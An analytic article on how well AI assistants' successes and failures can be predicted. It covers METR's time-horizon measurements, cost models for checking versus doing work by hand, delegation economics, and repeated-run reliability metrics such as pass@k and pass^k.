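# Predicting which tasks an AI assistant will get right, and the cost of not knowing

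## What a 50 per cent success rate does and does not tell a user

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. Researchers mostly measure them by giving them a set of tasks with checkable solutions and calculating the success rate, which is the share of tasks completed correctly. This rate describes the whole set, but a user must decide whether to give the assistant a single task and how far to trust the result. How much the rate helps with that decision depends on how the failures are distributed across the tasks and whether anyone can predict them.

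### Three assistants that are right half the time

Three hypothetical assistants each get 50 of the same 100 tasks right. The coin-toss assistant has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task, regardless of earlier results. The labelled assistant always succeeds on 50 of the tasks and always fails on the other 50, and its user can see which are which, as if each task were labelled. The unlabelled assistant has the same split, but its user can't tell which tasks it will get right.

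One pass through the 100 tasks would not tell the three assistants apart, but repeated passes would, because the assistants differ in their per-task success rate, the share of repeated attempts at the same task that succeed. For the coin-toss assistant, this rate is 50 per cent on every task. For the other two, it is 100 per cent on half of the tasks and zero on the rest. The assistants also differ in consistency, which is how often repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. Two attempts by the coin-toss assistant agree half of the time, while two attempts by either of the others always agree. Consistency is not a merit in itself, since an assistant that fails at a task every time is perfectly consistent on it.

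Retrying helps only with the coin-toss assistant, and only if the user can recognise a good output. A second attempt at each failed task raises the number of successes from 50 to about 75, and a third raises it to about 87. A user who cannot recognise a good output has no more reason to trust the second attempt than the first. The labelled and unlabelled assistants fail the same 50 tasks however often the user asks.

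Forecasters judge a forecast by two standards, calibration and discrimination, and the three assistants show why one is not enough. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If it is perfect, 80 per cent of the answers given 80 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

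Someone who gives every task a 50 per cent chance of success is perfectly calibrated for all three assistants, but has an AUROC of 0.5 for each, so the forecast is useless for choosing between tasks. With the coin-toss assistant nobody can do better, because nothing known before the attempt predicts the result. The labelled assistant's user gets an AUROC of 1 immediately. Anyone who had already run the tasks could also get an AUROC of 1 with the unlabelled assistant, but this user lacks that knowledge. Users can also be miscalibrated. Overconfidence is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a user who expects 80 of the 100 tasks to succeed is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

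Good discrimination allows selective use, in which the user hands over only the tasks, or accepts only the outputs, that they judge likely enough to be right. This reduces coverage, the share of tasks that remain with the system. The user of the labelled assistant hands over 50 tasks, gets 50 correct results and does the other 50 by hand, so coverage is 50 per cent and the success rate on the tasks handed over is 100 per cent. A user of either of the other assistants who hands over 50 tasks picked at random gets about 25 correct results, so coverage is also 50 per cent but the success rate is still about 50 per cent.

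A user who cannot predict which outputs will be right can only check them afterwards. Verification cost is the time, money or expertise needed to find out whether an output is correct. When checking takes nearly as much as doing the work, an assistant that is right half the time saves this user little or nothing. Users of both the coin-toss and the unlabelled assistant must check 100 outputs to find 50 good ones. If they skip the check, they will also act on the 50 bad ones. Each of those is an undetected error, which is a wrong output that someone acts on after it passes the check or goes unchecked.

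When tasks recur, one check of the unlabelled assistant's output shows whether it will get that task right for as long as the system stays the same, whereas checking the coin-toss assistant's output gives no information about its next attempt at the same task. A user with a steady round of repeated jobs can therefore check the unlabelled assistant once on each job and reuse the results. This does not help a user whose tasks are all new, unless some feature of the checked tasks also predicts success on the unchecked ones. Such predictions are often poor, because these systems succeed on some tasks and fail on others that look similar or easier to a person, a pattern that writers on AI often call a "jagged frontier".

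### A measured half: METR's time horizon

Real systems fall somewhere between these cases. The best-known 50 per cent measure for them comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. It is not the time the agent takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

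METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in 2025. Picking out the file likely to hold a password from a list of file names takes a person a few seconds. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data takes a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours. METR measures these times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate the average, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. The agent attempts each task six times independently.

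METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success. In one common way of writing it,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. With h at one hour and b at 1, a 15-minute task comes out at 80 per cent and a four-hour task at 20 per cent. The curve has only those two adjustable numbers, h and b, and they have to fit everything from tasks of seconds to tasks of many hours.

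An assistant with a two-hour horizon could resemble either the coin-toss assistant or the unlabelled one, and the curve would look the same. METR says that real assistants fall between the two, and gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about one third, failed every time on about one third, and had mixed results on the rest.

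Those thirds are enough to work out how well anyone could have predicted GPT-5's results. If each task in the middle third succeeds half of the time, half of all attempts succeed. Two thirds of the successes come from the always-succeed tasks, two thirds of the failures come from the always-fail tasks, and the rest of both come from the mixed tasks. A forecaster who knows every task's exact success rate will rank a randomly drawn success above a randomly drawn failure unless both come from mixed tasks, which happens in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of draws. Those draws are ties and count as half, so the forecaster's AUROC is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94.

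So the agent is much nearer to the unlabelled assistant than to the coin-toss one. Its failures are mostly concentrated in particular tasks, so they could in principle be predicted. Retrying therefore helps little. With a perfect check, a second attempt at every failed task would raise the success rate from 50 to about 58 per cent, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67 per cent. Selective use could help much more. A user who knew the success rate for each task could hand over only the reliable third and have all of them done correctly, or hand over two thirds and have three quarters of those done correctly.

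Task length gives the user almost none of this. All the tasks in that band are about equally long, so the fitted curve gives each nearly the same forecast, close to 50 per cent. That forecast is about right on average, but its AUROC for choosing which two-hour task to hand over is barely above 0.5, compared with the 0.94 that full knowledge would allow.

The 0.94 is a rough estimate. If the mixed tasks differ among themselves, some at 20 per cent and others at 80, a perfect forecaster could rank those too and the figure would rise. A more serious doubt is whether GPT-5 would "always" pass or fail the tasks in the outer thirds. If its result also rests on six runs per task, it would pass all six runs of a task with a true success rate of 90 per cent slightly more than half of the time. If the outer thirds were really at 90 and 10 per cent, the ceiling would drop to about 0.86. The sample of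 tasks is also small. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time, and if the band from 90 minutes to 3 hours holds no more than that, each third is four or five tasks. The split also comes from METR's older set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, with a 95 per cent interval from 117 to 480. The rough shape, with a large share of tasks at each extreme, is probably more reliable than the exact thirds.

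Success rates near 50 per cent also occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of the company's own agents in October 2026 at 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Rates by kind of work ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models, so knowing the kind of task helps a user predict whether the agent will succeed.

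### Why a two-hour horizon is no licence to delegate two-hour tasks

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors rejects the common reading that a horizon of X hours means people can hand over any shorter task. He writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the probability of success is 98 per cent or more, namely those where reliability is critical and checking is hard. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. To get from horizons to time saved, one would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking outputs and writing things themselves.

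The formula shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the user requires a higher success rate. Going from 50 to 80 per cent raises the odds of success from even to four to one. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, pointed out at the time that this cut the horizon from an hour to around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's first results of early 2025. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gave a horizon of less than a minute. Epoch AI rightly called this a naive extrapolation, but it shows that a one-hour horizon offered little assurance to anybody who needed near-certainty.

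The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons later widened. METR's February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since revised, were 14 and a half hours at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent, a factor of about 14, compared with 4 for the older model. In the formula, that means a smaller b and a flatter curve, on which the model still fails about one in three tasks a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon. If the fit is right, length has become a weaker guide to success. The January note gives a reason for caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately, and improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

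William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption in METR's model that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily for shorter and longer tasks. A user who delegates the 3-minute jobs and keeps the 25-minute ones is therefore choosing by a difference in length that, on these tasks, hardly affects whether the AI succeeds.

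No measured horizon exists for success rates close to 100 per cent, where a cautious user would most like one. METR estimated in its January note that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If broken tasks limited every model to a 98 per cent success rate, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

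Even the 50 per cent figures are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a fitting mistake by itself lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, many of them with guessed human times, and to a test that the model had nearly exhausted. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but the horizons themselves could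 shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between people. The trend is therefore more reliable than the individual horizons, but it does not help a user decide whether to give a model a particular task.

METR's two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer with little background two hours, and someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and agents do markedly worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR also found that horizons vary by field, with those for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations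 of METR's chart imply.

The newest measurements are far above GPT-5's. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks of about a human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure presumably still refers to a 50 per cent success rate. If so, users are now as uncertain about a week's work as they used to be about a morning's, and they have much more to read when checking the result.

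The update also covers work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff graded new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. A user who knows the success rate is zero can avoid giving models such tasks, but no such rule works for the two-hour programming tasks, on which GPT-5's results split into thirds.

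## Theory: when a half-reliable assistant is worth using

Whether an assistant saves time on a task depends on four quantities. W is the time the task takes by hand, v is the time it takes to check the assistant's output, p is the assistant's success rate, and L is the loss from an undetected error, expressed in minutes like W and v. The simplest calculation assumes that the assistant's own work takes no time or money, that a check is always correct, and that a person who redoes a failed task needs the full W and gets it right.

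### The cost of one task

A user who ignores the assistant spends W. A user who accepts every output unseen pays L for each failure, which averages (1 − p)L per task. A user who checks every output and redoes the failures by hand pays

v + (1 − p)W

per task. That is less than W only if v is less than pW, because every check costs v and only a fraction p of them spare the user the work. An assistant that is right half of the time is therefore worth checking only if a check takes less than half as long as the task.

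Suppose the task takes an hour by hand, the assistant is right half of the time, and an undetected error takes ten hours to repair (W = 60, p = 0.5, L = 600). If checking takes 15 minutes, the user spends 45 minutes per task on average, a quarter less than by hand. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and the user would do better without the assistant. Skipping the checks leads to an average of 300 minutes of repairs per task. A user who knew which half of the tasks the assistant gets right would average 30 minutes, spending an hour on half of the tasks and no time on the rest. Not knowing therefore adds 15 minutes per task when checks take 15 minutes, and 30 minutes when they take 40, because the best remaining choice is then to work by hand.

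Real checks miss errors. If a check catches a share k of them, the cost becomes

v + (1 − p)(kW + (1 − k)L).

With a 15-minute check that catches 80 per cent of errors, this comes to 99 minutes. Of 100 outputs, 50 are wrong and 10 of those slip through, which adds 60 minutes to the average per task. To beat working by hand, the 15-minute check would have to catch more than 94 per cent of errors. A 30-minute check that catches 98 per cent is still worse than working by hand, at about 65 minutes per task.

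Some of the other assumptions understate the assistant's value. A failed output may contain usable work, and if that halves the time for the redo, using the assistant with a 40-minute check takes 55 minutes on average and becomes worthwhile. People also make mistakes. If 5 per cent of hand-made results contain a serious error, working by hand takes the equivalent of 90 minutes once the harm from those errors is counted. The policy with perfect 15-minute checks then takes 60, so the saving doubles to 30 minutes. However, the time a user spends writing the request and waiting should be added to v, which reduces the saving.

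Retrying saves time with an assistant that was already worth checking, but it can't make one worth checking if it wasn't. The coin-toss assistant has the same independent chance of success on every attempt, so a user who keeps asking until an output passes the check spends v/p on average, which is 30 minutes with the quick check and 80 with the slow one. This beats working by hand when v/p < W, the same condition as before. The unlabelled assistant fails the same tasks every time, so retrying only adds time.

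### Three regions of confidence

A user who can put a chance of success c on the particular task can choose between policies case by case. The task costs W by hand, v + (1 − c)W with a check, and (1 − c)L without one. If L is greater than W, comparing these in pairs gives the rule:

- work by hand if c is below v/W;
- use the output unchecked if c is above 1 − v/(L − W);
- check the output if c lies in between.

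In the worked example with the 15-minute check, the user should check the output when their confidence in it is between 25 and about 97 per cent. With the 40-minute check, that range narrows to between 67 and 93 per cent. When a check takes 54 minutes, the two boundaries meet at 90 per cent, and with any slower check the user should either trust the output or do the work themselves. The upper boundary also depends heavily on the stakes. With the 15-minute check, the user can stop checking at 75 per cent confidence if an undetected error loses them 120 minutes rather than 600, but only at 99.7 per cent if it loses them 6,000.

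GPT-5 always succeeds on roughly a third of METR's two-hour tasks, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The table uses this split to show how much time a user could save by knowing in advance which tasks it will get right. It gives the average minutes per task for different policies in the worked example, where the user redoes every detected failure by hand, and assumes GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each mixed task.

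| Policy | 15-minute check | 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 60 | 60 |
| Everything unchecked | 300 | 300 |
| Everything checked, all errors caught | 45 | 70 |
| Everything checked, 80 per cent of errors caught | 99 | 124 |
| User knows each task's success rate, results in thirds | 35 | 40 |
| User knows every result in advance | 30 | 30 |

A decent forecast can be worth much less than this. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and the user knows each one exactly. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.83, but with 15-minute checks they lower the average cost only from 45 minutes to about 43. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are likely enough to succeed to be used unchecked, and 72 per cent still need a check. With 40-minute checks, the same forecasts lower the average cost from 60 minutes to about 55.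 The saving depends on how many tasks the forecast moves past one of the two boundaries, which AUROC does not measure.

The upper boundary is a form of Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when its preferred class has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. Similarly, the user of an assistant needs to know only which side of a boundary a task falls on. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for declining vary from case to case.

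For the user of an assistant, declining means doing the task by hand. This incurs a loss of W, compared with L for an undetected error. In the worked example W/L is 0.1, so Chow's threshold is 90 per cent. Checking the output is a way to decline with a smaller loss, v. When the output is wrong, the check replaces L with W, the loss from redoing the task. The relevant ratio is therefore v/(L − W), about 0.03, and the threshold rises to 97 per cent.

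Chow also worked out how fast errors fall as a system declines more cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, so the first rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove fewer. A user who gives up outputs that are wrong half of the time avoids one error for every two given up. Once only outputs with at least 97 per cent confidence remain, the next ones rejected are wrong about 3 per cent of the time, so avoiding one more error means giving up about 33 outputs, a much larger loss of coverage.

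All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Chow's rule is optimal only when they are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far from the true values. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal decision to decline as a function of the distance between a classifier's estimated probabilities and the true ones. In the worked example, a user who believes an output is 98 per cent likely to be right will skip the check. If the true figure is 90 per cent, the user loses an average of 60 minutes, as much time as doing the task by hand would take. Checking would have reduced the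 average loss to 21 minutes.

### How an average misleads: Gans's model

Many users know only how well a model does overall and have no estimate for their particular task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this situation. It places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model has the correct answer at scattered points, called knowledge points, and has to interpolate between them. The correct answer varies randomly along the line (as a Brownian motion), so answers can differ more the further apart their tasks are. In a gap of length X between two knowledge points, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is d(X − d)/X. This error is zero at the ends, reaches X/4 in the middle and averages X/6 over the gap.

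Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox. A random spot is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps take up more room. A walker whose limit is an average of 6 metres should therefore refuse the bridge, even though its average span is only 5 metres. When the knowledge points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

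In the model, using an output is worth 1 − (expected squared error)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and not using it is worth 0. Tolerance is high when stakes are low or checks are easy. With λ knowledge points per unit of length, the expected squared error averages 1/(3λ) over all tasks. A blind user, who can't tell tasks apart and must use the assistant for all of them or none, should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who judged by the average gap between knowledge points would set the threshold at 1/(6λ) and adopt the assistant when q is too low.

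A sighted user, who can see the expected error of each task, does better than a blind one by using the model only where that error is below q. Some tasks always lie near a knowledge point, so the sighted user gains something however sparse the points are. At the blind user's threshold, the density of knowledge points at which blind adoption is worth nothing, Gans's formulas give the sighted user about a third of the value of an error-free model, from using the model on roughly 60 per cent of tasks. With half as many knowledge points, blind adoption would lose as much per task as an error-free model would gain, so the blind user should abstain, while the sighted user still gets about 18 per cent of the error-free value. Gans calls the sighted user "calibrated", but the gain comes from telling tasks with low expected error from those with high expected error, which forecasters call discrimination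 rather than calibration.

Better models do not remove the problem in this picture. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones. Errors shrink everywhere, so more users find it worthwhile to adopt the assistant blindly, and seeing each task's error adds less benefit. Gans also considers a slower "reasoning" mode that costs more and reduces errors. A user who sees each task's error should use the fast mode where the error is small, use reasoning where it is moderate, and abstain where it is large if reasoning is not accurate enough for the stakes. This is much like the division between trusting, checking and working by hand.

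Gans does not fit the model to data, so it explains a mechanism but does not estimate its size. Its tasks lie on a single line, its answers are numbers with larger or smaller errors, and checking an answer is represented only by a higher q. The inspection paradox also depends on how a benchmark picks its tasks. It misleads users if the benchmark weights every area of knowledge equally, however many tasks fall in it. If the benchmark draws tasks in the proportions users meet them, its average already includes the long gaps, and a blind user can rely on it.

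### When the worker and the employer bear different costs

So far this section has assumed that the person who checks the work also bears the consequences of any errors. In a workplace, the employee does the checking, but most of the harm from errors falls on the employer or a client. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of tasks to delegate and how much effort to put into checking the results. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes any task where they catch one. The worker maximises their own payoff, and the model then calculates the institution's payoff from that choice.

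The worker ends up in one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. The switches between them are abrupt because, for a given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in the share delegated. The worker delegates everything if the line slopes up and nothing if it slopes down, so a tiny change in skill or cost that reverses the slope moves them from one extreme to the other.

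The main numerical example in Huang and colleagues shows how large the jump can be. The worker succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks and the AI at 65 per cent. A success gains the worker 8 and a failure loses them 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors at all has no reason to check its output. Manual work gives this worker 4.5 minus the cost of the effort, and unchecked delegation gives 3.1, so they switch to delegation when the effort costs more than 1.4. At that point the institution's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 4.9, so two workers who differ only slightly in speed can be worth very different amounts to their employer.

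With the same numbers, a better AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose the worker's effort costs 1. When the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, manual work is worth 3.5 to the worker and delegation 3.1, so they do the tasks themselves and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, delegation is worth 3.8 and the worker switches. The institution's payoff then falls to 6.2, because an assistant that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has replaced a person who succeeds 75 per cent of the time. This loss occurs whenever the AI's success rate is between about 68 per cent, where this worker starts to delegate, and about 74 per cent, where the institution breaks even, although nobody is careless or misinformed. A small gain in checking skill can do similar harm if it leads a worker to delegate before they catch enough errors.

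In terms of the worked example, L is different for the employee and the firm. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to an undetected error, but the employee who let it through loses only 120. If a check takes 15 minutes, the employee stops checking at 75 per cent confidence, while the firm would want checks up to 97 per cent.

Huang and colleagues relax many of their assumptions, allowing tasks to vary in difficulty, failed work to be partly redone, and beliefs about the AI to be mistaken. When delegating more becomes progressively harder, the jump becomes gradual, but there is still a region where the institution loses. That region grows when workers overestimate the AI or lack time to do the job by hand, and shrinks when the institution can observe checking and pays for it.

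The results follow from the assumed payoffs, and there is little evidence behind the numbers. To show how such numbers might be estimated, Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings and count a case as a success only if all 14 findings match the experts'. The clinician alone got 17 of 38 cases right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15, taking about a third less time than without it. Fitting the model to these results gives an estimate that the clinician detected 9 per cent of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a single case, the difference between 15 and 14, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a validation.

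### Which work people can afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the comparison of working and checking costs to a whole economy. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with a person's wage, and the cost of verifying the result with the most that anyone would pay for a check. Work that is cheap to automate falls in a "safe industrial zone" if it is affordable to verify and in a "runaway risk zone" if it is not. The remaining tasks are too expensive to automate, whether or not people can verify them.

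Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verification by multiplying a checker's wage by the time it takes for the truth to come out, then dividing by the checker's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Unlike v, their formula includes the time after the check itself, because a checker who signs off on an investment stays responsible for it long after reading the proposal. An expert sees faults sooner but charges more, so a check can become both quicker and more expensive. They also use the framework to explain why people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds.

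Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify to grow, because computing gets cheaper while human attention does not. They assume this difference without measuring it. If software takes over more of the checking, verification costs could fall too. They reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. In the worked example, a check that misses such errors has a low k, and the 99-minute result shows how much time is lost.

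Their summary measure, the "measurability gap", is also a poor guide to the amount of risky work. It is the share of tasks that machines can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. If machines can affordably do half of all tasks and people can affordably verify only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody can afford to check any of the machines' work. Their "verifiable share" avoids this problem because it counts only tasks that machines can affordably do and people can affordably verify. It is also closer to what a single user needs to know, which is whether they can check the tasks they would delegate.

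### What it costs to learn which tasks are safe

A user can learn how reliable an assistant is on one type of task by checking its work on many such tasks. Suppose they want to stop checking once they have evidence that it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 99 per cent or lower, the probability of n successes in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1). The user therefore needs 299 checks without a failure to claim more than 99 per cent success with 95 per cent confidence.

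At 15 minutes a check, that takes about 75 hours, and at 40 minutes about 200. The user recovers some of this time by keeping the good outputs, and when checks are quick, even checking every output saves time. Delay is the larger problem. Someone with five such tasks a week would need more than a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. A lower standard needs far fewer checks, 59 for 95 per cent and 29 for 90. In the worked example with the 15-minute check, the user can stop checking at about 97 per cent, which takes 107 checks, or nearly 27 hours.

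The test is also hard to pass. An assistant whose true success rate is exactly 99 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure, and one at 99.9 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A single failure raises the required number of tasks to 473. In practice, the user can establish a 99 per cent success rate only for an assistant that is considerably better than that.

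The calculation also assumes that the checked tasks are a random sample of future tasks, and its result is an average for the whole type. Success may be more uniform within a type narrower than "two-hour programming tasks", but each narrower type needs its own series of checks. Evidence from similar tasks can reduce the number of checks needed if the tasks really are similar.

Gans models this kind of learning too. His user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability, tests the model where they are least certain, and updates the estimates for similar tasks. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most information that t tests could give about reliability across all tasks. If reliability varies smoothly across d dimensions, γ grows no faster than about (log t)^(d+1). The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a narrow workflow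 with fixed templates than for open-ended work that varies in many ways. Gans calls this bound a speed limit, but it guarantees a minimum pace of learning and does not rule out a faster one.

Cautious users face a further obstacle, which Gans calls the abstention trap. They delegate only tasks where they believe the model is safe, so they get no new evidence about the others. When a new version improves on tasks they have learned to avoid, they do not notice or benefit until they try those tasks again. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse on any task. If it can be worse on some, users have to repeat some old checks as well as make new ones.

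### A generator of hypotheses that is wrong half of the time

An assistant that is right half the time can be worth using even if its user can't foresee its failures. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander (2019) imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. He argues that the box would soon be the most valuable object in the world. He guesses that this would still hold if only 10 or even 1 per cent of the hypotheses were true, and he calls even 0.1 per cent "pretty good".

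The cost formula supports his view. Nobody can produce such hypotheses by hand on demand, so the value of a true one, V, replaces W, and testing is worthwhile as long as v is less than pV. If half the hypotheses are true, the user needs an average of two tests for each discovery, and if 0.1 per cent are true, a thousand. Knowing in advance which half is true would save one test in two, which is little compared with the value of relativity. A calculator that gets one sum in ten wrong is different, because the obvious way to check a sum is to do it again. That makes v about equal to W, so the calculator is not worth using even though it is right 90 per cent of the time. The claim that a half-reliable assistant saves little therefore holds only where v is a large fraction of the value of a correct output. It fails for work where answers are hard to find and easy to confirm, such as factoring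 a large number, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

Alexander's argument depends on original ideas being much harder to come by than judgements about them. He extends it from boxes to thinkers, arguing that one good original idea among 99 bad ones can make a writer worth reading, because readers can discard the failures. A reader who used to make the same argument replied beneath the post that they regretted it. They pointed out that communities need some way of vetting whom to believe, and that an unreliable source may also mislead or manipulate people, which can disrupt their thinking for a long time. In the terms used here, a false idea can have a large L, and readers catch fewer false ideas than they expect. Alexander largely agreed and wished he had added more warnings, though he still thought the argument worth making.

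Alexander warns in his post that if 99 of someone's ideas are stupid, a reader should suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth that looks good. This caveat matters more as the success rate falls. Suppose a test passes 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones. If half of the hypotheses are true, about 94 per cent of those that pass are true. If only 1 per cent are true, about 14 per cent of those that pass are, and the user needs a second, better test before acting on any of them. If the box produces cancer cures, which Alexander suggests trying on rats and volunteers, that second test is a clinical trial, and some of the harm from false cures falls on the volunteers.

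## Repeated tests: do the same tasks fail each time?

Researchers give an agent the same tasks several times to see whether it fails the same ones each time. Retrying saves time only if the agent can succeed at a task it failed before, and a list of trusted tasks is useful only if it succeeds at them consistently. Researchers may then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request or the format in which a database returns dates, and check whether the success rate drops.

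### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two figures summarise a set of repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a task with a per-task success rate of 0.8 and five independent attempts,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The same agent scores almost 100 per cent on one measure but only about a third on the other, pass^k, which drops to 11 per cent with ten attempts. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 would score 80 per cent on both measures, however many attempts it had. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much of an agent's failure is due to chance.

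Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a good output and ask again, while pass^k suits a job that has to go right every time it recurs, such as a monthly payroll run. The Working Prototype's blog post *build for reliability* objects that every laboratory reports pass@k and almost none reports pass^k, although a deployed agent gets only one conversation with each person. But the chance that a single conversation goes well is the plain success rate, which can be far higher than pass^k. The post adds that on τ-bench, a customer-service test from 2024, the best agents scored below 25 per cent when all eight runs had to succeed. If every task were equally hard, a success rate of 84 per cent on each task would produce that result.

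### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in this way. The oldest, including GPT-4 Turbo, date from early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions with short, checkable answers, and finding them requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

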